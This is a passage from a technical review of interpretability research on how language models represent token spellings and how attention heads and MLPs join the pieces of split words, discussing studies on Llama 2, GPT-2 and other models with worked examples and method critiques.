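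In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied when this learning happens. They generated vocabularies of random "words" that were all 4, all 6 or all 8 characters long, and trained small transformers on 19 tasks. Seven tasks rearranged or replaced whole words, and 12 involved letters, such as removing every r or reversing the letters in each word. A model could learn a token's spelling only from many examples with the token in the input and its letters in the output, or the reverse.

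Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. With a vocabulary of 8,192 four-character tokens, a model with 10 million parameters hadn't reached the rise after 750,000 training steps, while a model with 45 million reached it at 180,000 and one with 150 million at 81,000. When the researchers added a small module that let each token attend to its own letters, even the smallest model reached the rise in 77,000 steps.

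Cosma and colleagues borrow their explanation from percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into one connected network. Each link is a learned fact that a certain token contains a certain letter. Below a threshold number of links, the model has only isolated facts. Above it, the facts connect and the model can generalise. The threshold grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so four times as many tokens should take about twice as many training steps. When they rescaled the training curves this way, the rises lined up across vocabulary sizes.

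The curves fit the theory, but the researchers didn't observe the links themselves. The sudden rise may also be partly due to the scoring, which required the whole output to be exactly right. If a sentence has 64 letters and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it produces a perfect sentence about once in 850 attempts. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, and cite earlier work in which less strict measures shifted at the same points.

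Spelling may also matter little for ordinary prediction. Itzhak and Levy initialized one RoBERTa model with embeddings that already encoded the spelling of its tokens and another with random embeddings, then trained both. From step 1,000 onward, their validation losses never differed by more than 0.01.

### Spelling out whole tokens

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) traced letter information through the layers of LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B while they spelled words. Smaller models, of around 3 billion parameters, had spelled too poorly to be useful. Every test item was a single token of at least five lowercase letters that begins a word, including fragments such as "immedi". Using only single tokens matters because, if a word were split into "token" and "s", a model could get the last letter from the second token without any information about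 the letters in the first.

The prompt gave three examples of words followed by their letters, then a new token. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens without error, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. These scores aren't strictly comparable because each model had its own set of tokens. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy declined for later letters but stayed above 70% up to the fifth.

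Hiraoka and Inui then trained five MLP probes on the embeddings, one to predict the letter at each of the first five positions in a token. The first-letter probes exceeded 80% accuracy on unseen tokens for every model except Amber, where accuracy was much lower. Accuracy fell steadily for later letters, and the probes fell further behind the models' own spelling. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the models can take the first letter from the embedding but depend on higher layers for the rest.

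Amber has the smallest vocabulary of the four, with 32,000 tokens compared with 128,256 for LLaMA3-8B, and the least letter information in its embeddings. Cosma and colleagues' results would suggest that it should have the most. But the four models also differ in their training data, and real text contains misspellings, rhymes and spelled-out words that could easily outweigh the effect of vocabulary size.

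### Presence, count and position

Hiraoka and Inui explain in a footnote that they used MLPs because linear probes couldn't extract letter information from the embeddings. But MW and JB's linear probes had worked well on GPT-J. The results differ partly because the studies trained their probes to predict different things. This difference would matter if, for example, an embedding had one direction for each letter and stored a three-letter word by giving its first letter a strength of 3, its second 2 and its third 1.

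| Word | t | e | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| eat | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ate | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A linear probe can detect whether a word contains a t by checking whether t's strength is above zero. It can also find the first letter, which always has the largest strength. It can't identify the second letter, whose strength of 2 lies between those of the first and third, because the probe's score for a letter can only rise or only fall as that letter's strength increases. An MLP can identify it. Strength alone doesn't determine how many times a letter appears, since p has a strength of 3 both in "pat", where it comes first, and in "app", where it comes second and third. Probes for letter counts, like those of Datta and colleagues, therefore test for different information than probes for presence or position.

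GPT-J's embeddings may encode a token's later letters along the same directions as first letters, but more weakly. That would fit MW and JB's finding that, as they increased $k$, the first wrong answer was the token's second letter in 41.7% of cases, the third in 24.3%, the fourth in 10.7% and the fifth in 5.4%.

The choice of target can't be the whole explanation, because Hiraoka and Inui also probed for the first letter. But they used different models and longer tokens, and they scored the probes only on unseen tokens. Token length makes a large difference. In Sato and Sasano's small model, probes for letter presence reached 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on those of seven or more. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) similarly found that models do worse on questions about a letter's position when the letter is inside a longer token.

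### The breakthrough layer

A model spells "token" one letter at a time, predicting each letter from the residual stream at the position just before it. Hiraoka and Inui therefore moved their probes to that position. For the third letter, they read the stream at the "o", after the model had written "t o", and tried to predict "k" from each layer.

The probes had some success in the early layers, got worse in the middle layers, and then improved sharply at what Hiraoka and Inui call the breakthrough layer. This layer was about 45% of the way through LLaMA3-8B and later in Gemma-7B. In Amber, the improvement was smaller. By the last layer, the probes matched the model's own spelling accuracy, as expected, since the stream there has to contain the letter the model is about to write.

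LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B also showed a dip right after the embedding, and Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the first layer may disrupt the letter information. A simpler explanation is that the embedding probe reads the vector of "token" itself, while the later probes read positions that initially contain nothing about that word.

Attention heads must have brought the information to the "o" position. They could have copied the identity of "token", and MLPs at "o" could then have looked up its third letter. Or MLPs at "token" could have retrieved the letters first, and the heads could then have carried those to "o". Probes at "o" would give the same result in both cases, but probing the residual stream at "token" in the middle layers would help to distinguish them.

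Hiraoka and Inui also looked for MLP neurons that contribute to spelling. If a neuron has the activation $\bar w$ when the model is about to write the letter $c$, its attribution is

$$\text{Attr} = \frac{\bar w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_c\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20$$

where $P_c$ is the probability of $c$ when the neuron is set to the value in brackets. This raises the neuron from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the probability. A neuron counted as a "knowledge neuron" for a position if it was in the top 1% for at least 75% of 1,000 tokens.

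These neurons clustered in the middle layers, roughly around the breakthrough, and near the end. Neurons for the first letter were mostly in the middle, and those for later letters were mostly near the end. In LLaMA3-8B, ablating the 100 most influential neurons for the first or second letter reduced accuracy only modestly, but ablating those for the third letter or beyond reduced it more.

The name is somewhat misleading. The third letter differs from token to token, so a neuron that only made the letter k more likely could never be in the top 1% for three quarters of the tokens. The neurons that qualify must help with many different letters, perhaps by making single letters more likely in general. They may be necessary for spelling without storing how any particular word is spelled.

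### Attention to the word being spelled

Hiraoka and Inui expected the breakthrough to depend on attention, since the model has to look back at the word it is spelling. They measured how much attention the word received from itself, the colon after it and each letter the model wrote. They averaged these weights over 1,000 correctly spelled tokens and all the heads in each layer. In LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the layer with the highest average was also the breakthrough layer. In Amber, the two layers differed, and the word received less attention overall.

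This fits the idea that heads in the breakthrough layer fetch information from the word, but it doesn't identify a specialised head, because Hiraoka and Inui didn't test heads individually. In a layer with 32 heads, the average weight on the word would be about 0.038 if one specialised head put 0.9 on it and the other 31 put 0.01 each, but it would be the same if all 32 put 0.038 on it and none was specialised.

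The average also includes the word's attention to itself, which moves no information to another position. Before averaging, Hiraoka and Inui excluded attention to the start-of-text marker and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one. This keeps attention sinks from dominating the average, but it can exaggerate the role of a head that attends almost entirely to the marker. A head that puts 0.98 of its attention on the marker, 0.01 on the word and 0.01 elsewhere would count as giving the word half of its attention.

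## Heads that join the pieces of a split word

After a tokenizer splits a word, the last piece has to receive information about the earlier ones before the model can treat the pieces as a unit. Researchers first noticed heads in translation models that might do this.

### Early sightings in translation models

The encoder of a translation transformer reads the source sentence, and its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, plotted the attention patterns of all 96 heads in each of several encoders and inspected them by eye for ten sentences per language pair. In some heads, especially in the first layer, each token attended to itself. In others, each token attended to the one before or after it. One or two heads typically attended to every occurrence of the same subword. They found no clear pattern in about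 a fifth of the heads. They suggested that an encoder might gather several subwords into one position and read from it in a higher layer, but they didn't identify a head that did the gathering.

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) reported a head that joins the pieces of a split word in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*. They replaced softmax, which gives every token some weight, with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Each head learned its own setting $\alpha$ between 1 (ordinary softmax) and 2. At $\alpha = 2$, the function subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the threshold is 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

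In Correia and colleagues' English-to-German model, a first-layer head with $\alpha = 1.91$ usually attended only to the current token. When neighbouring tokens were pieces of one word, or parts of a hyphenated word, it often spread its attention over two or three of them. The researchers scored each head by the largest share of attention that any piece of a word gave to the word's other pieces. The best two heads scored 88.5% and 89.8%, while no head in the ordinary softmax model scored above 80%.

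These scores make the heads seem to join pieces more than they do. For a word with only one token, Correia and colleagues used the attention that the token gave to itself, so a head in which every token attended only to itself would get the maximum score on every unsplit word. Their examples of attention spreading across a word's pieces are better evidence, although they didn't remove the head to see whether translation got worse.

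### Defining a merging head by what it contributes

Ferrando and Voita looked for similar heads in Llama 2-7B, using 1,000 sentences of web text. Because attention weights can be misleading, they instead used their distance-based measure of how much each vector contributes to a sum. They divided each contribution by the total, so the contributions to the residual stream at each position and layer add up to 100%.

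They count a head as a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence comes from the previous token. A subword merging head has to meet two conditions:

- In at least 70% of cases, a later piece of a word gets more than half of the head's influence from earlier pieces of the same word.
- In at least 70% of cases, the head's total influence on the first piece of a word is no more than 0.005%.

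The second condition is necessary because every previous-token head would pass the first one on two-piece words, where the previous token is always the earlier piece. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the phrase "pure unhappiness", the two kinds of head would behave as follows:

| Current token | Previous-token head reads from | Subword merging head reads from |
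|---|---|---|
| un | pure | almost nothing |
| h | un | un |
| appiness | h | un, h or both |

A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so it can't stop attending at "un". But it can put its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, such as an attention sink, and then it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A definition based on attention weights could therefore miss the difference between a head that adds information at "un" and one that adds almost none.

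To compare heads, Ferrando and Voita measured how often each head's contribution exceeded an importance threshold of 1%. Llama 2-7B had several previous-token heads, and almost all of them were by far the most important heads in their layers. The subword merging heads were in the lower layers and were also among the most important there.

A head is "important" here if it supplies a noticeable share of the vector at some position, which doesn't show that the model's prediction depends on the head. Ferrando and Voita also observe that merging heads are important only for later pieces, but the second condition guarantees much of that.

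They also have evidence, independent of the definition, that Llama 2 processes the beginning of a word differently from the rest. For each token, they listed the importance of every head and MLP, then used t-SNE, a method that places similar lists close together on a plane. First pieces and later pieces formed distinct groups. The tokenizer splits numbers into digits, and first digits and later digits also formed separate groups.

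A merging head can meet the 70% cut-offs and still have other functions. In Claude Haiku 3.5, for instance, the line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied is also active on years and multi-token words.

### How "iens" finds "sap"

Kamoda and colleagues looked for heads in GPT-2's first layer whose weights would connect the pieces of a split word. They used " sapiens", which the tokenizer splits into " sap" and "iens". Their decomposition of the attention score includes a term that depends only on the embeddings of the current token and the token it attends to. They computed this term with "iens" as the current token and each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as the attended token.

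For the token "iens", heads 4 and 7 (of 12, numbered from 0) both ranked " sap" first. Head 7 ranked "Al" second and " al" fifth, which would form "Aliens" and " aliens". Head 7 also ranked "Tok" first for "yo", and head 4 ranked "Liber" first for "tarian".

Head 7 also connects whole words. For " Jackson" its top-ranked tokens included " Michael", " Peter" and " Janet", and for " chloride" they included " sodium" and " vinyl". At the level of vocabulary tokens, the head does not distinguish a split word from a common phrase, since both are pairs of tokens that often occur together.

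To test this beyond a few examples, Kamoda and colleagues counted how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. For each current token, they ranked the whole vocabulary by the token term and checked whether the tokens that precede it in the text ranked near the top. They measured this with AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

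In a simplified, invented example, "iens" follows " sap" 60 times and " al" 40 times, and never follows " dog" or " the". A head ranks the four tokens in the order " sap", " dog", " al", " the". " sap" beats both of the wrong tokens, while " al" beats one of the two. Weighting by frequency gives

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

Averaged over the vocabulary, the actual results were:

| Head | AUROC | Head | AUROC |
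|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 | 0.29 |

Head 7 is the best candidate for joining, but the scores decline gradually, with no clear gap between joining heads and the rest. Head 4 ranked " sap" first for "iens" but scored only 0.69 overall, so a few striking examples can make a head look better than it is. The test also can't distinguish a head that joins word pieces from one that links any tokens that often appear next to each other, because it counts pairs like " North" and " Korea" the same way as " sap" and "iens".

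Some heads look unsuited to joining the pieces of a word. When Kamoda and colleagues plotted the token term for pairs of tokens, head 1 showed a bright diagonal, meaning that tokens scored highest when paired with copies of themselves. This resembles the translation heads that attended to every occurrence of the same subword. To build "sapiens", a head at "iens" has to read from " sap", but head 1 would favour another "iens". A diagonal doesn't rule out every useful connection, though, since head 1 also ranked " Barack" third for " Obama".

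### How position produces a previous-token head

Suppose a passage mentions the sap of a maple tree and, 200 words later, *Homo sapiens*. At "iens", the token term gives almost the same score to both occurrences of " sap", so something else has to favour the nearby one.

In GPT-2, the attention-score terms that contain position embeddings favor nearby tokens. One of the terms that depend only on position rises steadily with the position of the token the head reads from. Since a head can't read from later tokens, this term is highest for the most recent ones. Another term, which compares the position embeddings of the two tokens, oscillates but is also high for nearby tokens.

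Kamoda and colleagues added these two terms and applied softmax for a token at position 500. The resulting weights were concentrated on the last few tokens. Head 7's average attention on real text had a similar shape. The prediction failed for head 1, which they attribute to its token term. Its token scores range from −47 to 127, while the term that compares positions spans only about 40, so matching tokens can easily outweigh closeness.

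Kamoda and colleagues also removed each term from the score in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. The two mixed terms, which combine a token with a position, mattered less than the token and position terms. Removing a term that depends only on the token being read from had a large effect. In head 7, this term tends to be higher for rare tokens (its rank correlation with frequency is −0.68). That might help the head read from fragments like " sap" more than from words like " the", but they didn't test this.

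A score that rises with position would make a head attend most to the current token, which is the latest one it can see. To attend to the previous token instead, the head can lower the score of any token that matches the current one. In an invented example with four different tokens, the position score rises by 2 at each step and a match costs 6:

| Token | Position score | Weight from position alone | Score with the match penalty | Final weight |
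|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three back | −6 | 0.002 | −6 | 0.016 |
| Two back | −4 | 0.016 | −4 | 0.115 |
| Previous | −2 | 0.117 | −2 | 0.853 |
| Current | 0 | 0.865 | −6 | 0.016 |

The head now puts 85% of its attention on the previous token without using any information about what that token is. Several heads in GPT-2's third and fourth layers work like this, and the clearest of them give the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. These heads work less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the penalty then applies to the previous token too. A head in the fifth layer uses the signals these heads write to the residual stream and attends almost exclusively to the previous token.

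These later heads don't depend on the exact position vectors that GPT-2 adds at the start. Averaging those vectors in groups of ten leaves the heads' attention patterns almost unchanged. Earlier heads can rebuild token order because each token can't attend to later ones, so its position affects how much text is available to it.

A previous-token head sends information from " the" to " cat" just as it does from " sap" to "iens". Joining should be selective, since a single-token word has no earlier pieces. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain how GPT-2 stops reading from nearby tokens for such words. The merging heads in Llama 2 are selective by definition, but Ferrando and Voita don't explain how those heads detect that a token begins a word.

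The method also doesn't carry over directly to newer models. Llama 3 has no learned position vectors or query biases, so some of the terms in the GPT-2 analysis don't exist there. Because the analysis stops at the first layer, it can't detect a joining head that relies on the output of an earlier head.

### When the whole word becomes readable

If these heads help build a representation of the whole word, it should appear at the last piece after they have acted. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for it in Llama 2-7B and three other models. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the stream at the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They counted the word as recovered if the closest embedding was the one for "cats".

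In Llama 2-7B, recovery became common from layer 8 and peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. It declined in later layers, possibly because the residual stream was starting to represent the next token instead of the current word. In total, 93.2% of the words were recoverable from at least one layer. When Kaplan and colleagues introduced a typo instead of splitting the correct word, recovery peaked at about 40%.

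These experiments included the 100 tokens before each word, so the model could have guessed the word from its context. The results were similar without that context, though recovery rates were slightly lower.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own for comparison, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the stream at the last piece into a different prompt, which asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed whichever layer the vector came from.

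The layer at which a word becomes readable therefore depends on the test. The first method requires the vector to resemble an input embedding, while the second uses the model to decode the vector. Success on the second also doesn't prove that the pieces have merged, because a vector at "appiness" that stored "un" and "h" separately could still let the model write out all three tokens in order.

Another experiment provides better evidence that the model recognises whole words. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling pieces between real words, keeping typical beginnings and endings in their usual positions. A classifier that compared each vector with its nearest neighbours distinguished words from nonwords at the last piece with 89% accuracy in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%, even though those pieces also occur in familiar combinations.

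They then measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first, much more than single-token words attended to the token before them. After that, the attention fell by up to about 90%, and in later layers it was lower than for single-token words. The timing fits the idea that early heads collect the pieces and later layers use the result. But these attention figures, like Hiraoka and Inui's, are averages over all the heads in a layer, so they can't show which heads are specialised.

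### What disappears at the last piece

The last piece also seems to lose information. The main example in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) is "patrolling", which Llama 2-7B's tokenizer splits into "pat" and "rolling". Neither piece has much to do with patrols. Feucht and colleagues propose that models have an implicit vocabulary that maps such sequences to the meanings of whole words. This vocabulary would also include names like "Neil Young" and expressions like "break a leg".

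They trained linear probes to recover neighbouring tokens from the streams of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. According to Kaplan and colleagues' summary, the models "forget" the preceding tokens at multi-token words and names, but not at single-token words. A probe at "rolling" would therefore have trouble recovering "pat", even though an early head had to bring information about "pat" there.

Feucht and colleagues treat this loss as a possible sign that the model is assembling the word, and use it to search for items in the implicit vocabulary. The highest-scoring sequences in one of their lists include "reticulum", "INSURANCE" and "hydroxyl", but also fragments of computer code and punctuation. The loss may therefore mark any familiar sequence that the model treats as a unit, whether or not it is a word.

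A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since an MLP probe might still find it. If it is gone, a head that reads only from "rolling" can't use the identity of "pat" to get the letters p, a and t. The model would then need either a stored spelling for "patrolling" as a whole or another head that reads directly from "pat", where the information may still be available.

### Cause and content

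None of these observations shows that the joining heads cause the whole-word representation. Ferrando and Voita measured contributions without removing any heads, and Kamoda and colleagues derived their result from the weights. Kaplan and colleagues did run a removal experiment, but on MLP outputs. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

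Part of that drop was inevitable, because they used the same kind of readout to choose the outputs and to measure the damage. They also tested the model's behaviour by having it name the capital of a country whose name they had split in two. Accuracy was 88% with the split names and 74% after random removals, but only 41% after they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name. This is good evidence that the model uses what the MLPs add, but it doesn't show which heads supplied the MLPs with the earlier piece.

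Removing one joining head might also be inconclusive, because in a two-piece word a joining head and a previous-token head read from the same position, and either could compensate for the loss of the other.

The information these heads send is just as uncertain. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of "iens" examines where a head reads but not what it copies from " sap". The head could be copying the token's identity, a more general signal such as "this word began with a fragment", or even the token's letters. Patching the activations at split words can help distinguish these possibilities.

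## What the joining heads send, and what the next layers do with it

Busigin and Pinter's *Inside the LLM Word Factory* uses interventions to test whether attention heads cause the whole-word representation and to find what they send to the last piece. Most of the experiments use Llama2-7B. The basic method is to copy part of the model's internal state from one split word to another that shares a piece with it, and see whether the second word starts to look like the first.

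### Scoring a split word

They took English words that the tokenizer encodes as one token and split them artificially. The model received the pieces after a start-of-text marker, with no other context. In a second run it received the same word as a single token. Busigin and Pinter compared the residual stream at the last piece, $h_{\text{split}}$, with the stream at the single token, $h_{\text{single}}$, and called their cosine similarity canonicity:

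$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{single}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{single}}\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. They measured it at Layer 30, the second-to-last of the model's 32 layers (numbered from 0), because similarity at about that depth best tracked the model's predictions.

The score depends heavily on where the word is split. When "shown" was split into "sh" and "own", it scored 0.96, and the model's most likely next tokens were nearly the same as after the unsplit word. When it was split into "show" and "n", it scored 0.29, and the most likely next token was "ights", as if the "n" were the start of "nights". "Gender" scored 0.98 when split into "g" and "ender", but 0.36 when split into "ge" and "nder".

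Across many words, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the fifth with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average) and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth (0.65 on average). So canonicity is related to how the model behaves, though a high score doesn't guarantee the same prediction.

### Pairs that share a piece

Each pair has one split with high canonicity and one with clearly lower canonicity. There are two kinds of pair, with over 6,000 of each.

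In the first kind, the two words share their last piece, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The embedding of "or" is identical in both runs, so any difference in the stream at "or" must have come from the first piece through attention.

In the second kind, the words share their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". The stream at "fo" is identical in both runs because "fo" can't read from later tokens. The heads therefore have the same information to fetch from it, and the difference between the words has to come from the last piece and from how the model combines the two pieces.

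Busigin and Pinter patched activations from the successful split into the failed one and measured how much of the gap this closed, which is the restoration score under another name. When they copied the output of Layer 1's attention at "or" from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or", they checked whether the result resembled the single token "poor". Averaged over all pairs of this kind, similarity to the successful word was 0.44 before the patch and 0.69 after it, compared with 0.91 in the successful run itself:

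$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} = 0.53$$

So the attention output of one early layer closed 53% of the gap. The patch also raised the share of cases in which the model's top next token matched the one for the successful word's single-token form, from 3.5% to 27.6%. Copying in the attention output from an unrelated word instead gave a match in 3.9% of cases.

For pairs with the same first piece, patching Layer 1's attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of Layer 1's MLP closed 52%. Patching attention had little effect because the attention outputs in the two runs were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.948). This similarity rules out the possibility that attention delivered a general signal that the pieces had formed a word, since its output should then have differed between the successful and the failed split.

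The MLP result is harder to interpret. The MLP's output at "od" depends on "od" itself, so patching it also copies information about the last piece that may have nothing to do with joining. Patching from an unrelated word closed 12% of the gap, which shows that the match between the words matters but doesn't separate the effect of joining from the effect of the last piece.

Removing MLP outputs gives some further support. Setting the Layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any layer, although removing Layer 0's output lowered it by a comparable amount. After Layer 3, removing any one layer's MLP output had little effect. Zero ablation can push a model into unnatural states, but that wouldn't easily explain why the damage is limited to the first few layers.

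### Three heads that work together

Busigin and Pinter then patched individual heads in Layer 1. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap. Patching heads 27, 24 and 28 together closed 39%, more than the sum of their separate effects. Patching the whole layer's attention closed 53%, so these three heads account for most of that effect.

Restoring all three heads together achieved more than the sum of restoring each alone, which suggests that they need to carry matching signals. If they were interchangeable, the combined effect should have been smaller than the sum. When only head 27 carries the signal for "po", heads 24 and 28 still carry the one for "err", and the MLP receives a mixture, a conflict that patching all three removes.

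Because the three heads act jointly, a single head may not be the right unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a language model in which one head attends mostly to the previous token, but other heads in the same layer also attend to it substantially. The paper breaks the attention weights into smaller components and finds one query component and one key component that produce this behaviour across several heads. Removing the interaction between these two components destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately. Heads 24, 27 and 28 might similarly be parts of one mechanism, but the paper studies a different model, and its result concerns where heads read, not what they copy.

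### Ordinary pairs of words

Early heads also read from the previous token when nothing needs joining. To test whether the effect was specific to split words, Busigin and Pinter built 1,000 sequences of two single-token words and paired sequences that shared a second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". They patched Layer 1's attention output at the second word as before.

Canonicity requires a single-token version, which a pair of separate words doesn't have, so they instead measured similarity to the Layer 30 stream of the run they had copied from. They rescored the split words the same way. The patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for pairs of separate words.

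Layer 1's attention therefore has about eight times as much effect on the final representation when the two tokens belong to one word. The control patched the attention of the whole layer, so it doesn't show that the three heads are inactive for ordinary words. They could send the identity of "the" to "cat" just as they send "po" to "or", and the MLP could make less use of it. In that case, they would be previous-token heads whose output matters most at split words. Ferrando and Voita's definition of a subword merging head is stricter, since it requires the head to add almost nothing at the first piece of a word.

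### A signal about the first piece

The output of these heads depends on which token the first piece is. Busigin and Pinter compared what each head wrote at the last piece for words with the same first piece and for words with different ones:

| Head | Same first piece | Different first piece |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

These are cosine similarities. Head 27 writes almost the same vector after "fo" whatever the last piece is, and a very different vector after another first piece. The whole layer's attention outputs had a similarity of 0.739 even when the first pieces differed, so much of what the layer writes is common to all words. The part that distinguishes first pieces is clearer in the three heads.

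Busigin and Pinter describe the signal from the joining heads as weak and trace it to the value vectors. It doesn't represent the finished word. The heads send nearly the same signal for "folder" and "food", and the MLP has to combine it with the last piece to get two different words.

Their experiments don't distinguish a list of letters from an arbitrary code for the token, since either signal would be constant for "fo" and different for other pieces. If the heads did send letters, their outputs for pieces such as "po" and "pod" should be more alike than those for "po" and "err", and a probe on their output should be able to name the letters of pieces outside its training set. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because a code for the token's identity could retain some of the letter information that embeddings contain.

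### Does the MLP look the word up?

According to Kaplan and colleagues, attention first gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the whole word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter agree on the order but dispute that the second step is retrieval. They multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP at the last piece by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They found no threshold or sudden step, and concluded that the MLP transforms its input continuously and doesn't look up a stored entry.

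The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well, because they scaled the MLP's output after the MLP had done its work. Suppose the stream at the last piece is (1, 0), the MLP looks up a stored vector (0, 1) and adds it, and the whole word's representation is (1, 1). Scaling the stored vector gives:

| $\alpha$ | Stream | Similarity to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.95 |
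| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| 4 | (1, 4) | 0.86 |

This toy MLP is a pure lookup, yet its curve still rises smoothly to a peak at $\alpha = 1$ and then declines. A better test would scale the signal the heads send into the MLP and check whether the MLP's output changes gradually or jumps.

The two positions are also more similar than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and say that several vectors combine to form a word, possibly in more than one layer. They contrast this with a dictionary that returns one entry per key.

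The two studies disagree more about timing. Kaplan and colleagues found that the MLPs start to add whole-word vectors around layers 3 and 4. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the MLPs have nearly finished their critical work by then. This may be partly because the studies asked different questions. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the layer where the vector resembles the word's input embedding, whereas Busigin and Pinter looked for the layers that determine the vector's final form. An early layer could determine which word it is, and later layers could then convert it to a more readable form.

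### Words of three to six pieces

Busigin and Pinter extended the experiments to words split into as many as six pieces. In one pair, "anticipation" was split into "ant", "ic", "ipa" and "tion", and "participation" into "part", "ic", "ipa" and "tion". Only the first piece differs, so information about it has to travel past two others to reach the last one.

This time they patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. The patch closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

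Distance matters as well as the number of pieces. In 4,609 three-piece pairs that differed only in the middle piece, the patch reached 80% at Layer 3, compared with Layer 5 when the first piece differed.

The final piece could read "ant" directly, or "ic" could read it first and pass the information on. To test this, Busigin and Pinter ran the model on the successful split and replaced the stream at a middle piece with the stream from the failed split. The token at that position is the same in both runs, so the replacement can only remove what the position has picked up from the first piece. Canonicity at the last piece fell, so the middle pieces pass information along.

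Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window came about one layer later for each position further right, as it would if the positions relayed information from one to the next. At the layer where the effect was largest, replacing the stream at every middle position lowered canonicity by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The five-piece drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position alone, so when only one position is replaced, the others partly compensate.

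Most of the canonicity remained, and the last piece probably gets much of its information directly. But these figures may understate the relays' contribution, because the replacement affected only one layer at a time, so a middle piece could read from the first piece again in the next layer.

### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the two-piece experiments on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention brought information from the first piece and the MLPs in the same or slightly later layers combined it with the last one. The number of layers this took varied a great deal, and the variation followed how each model represents position:

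- Learned absolute encoding, as in GPT-2, adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding.
- Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the attention score depends on the distance between tokens.
- ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to the distance.

The table shows how much of the gap was closed by patching the stream at the last piece after Layer 1, and the first layer at which the patch closed at least 80% of it.

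| Model | Encoding | Layers | Closed at Layer 1 | 80% (two pieces) | 80% (four pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 24 | 74.0% | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 62.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B | Rotary | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 51.9% | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 17 |
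| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT2-Large | Learned | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 15 |
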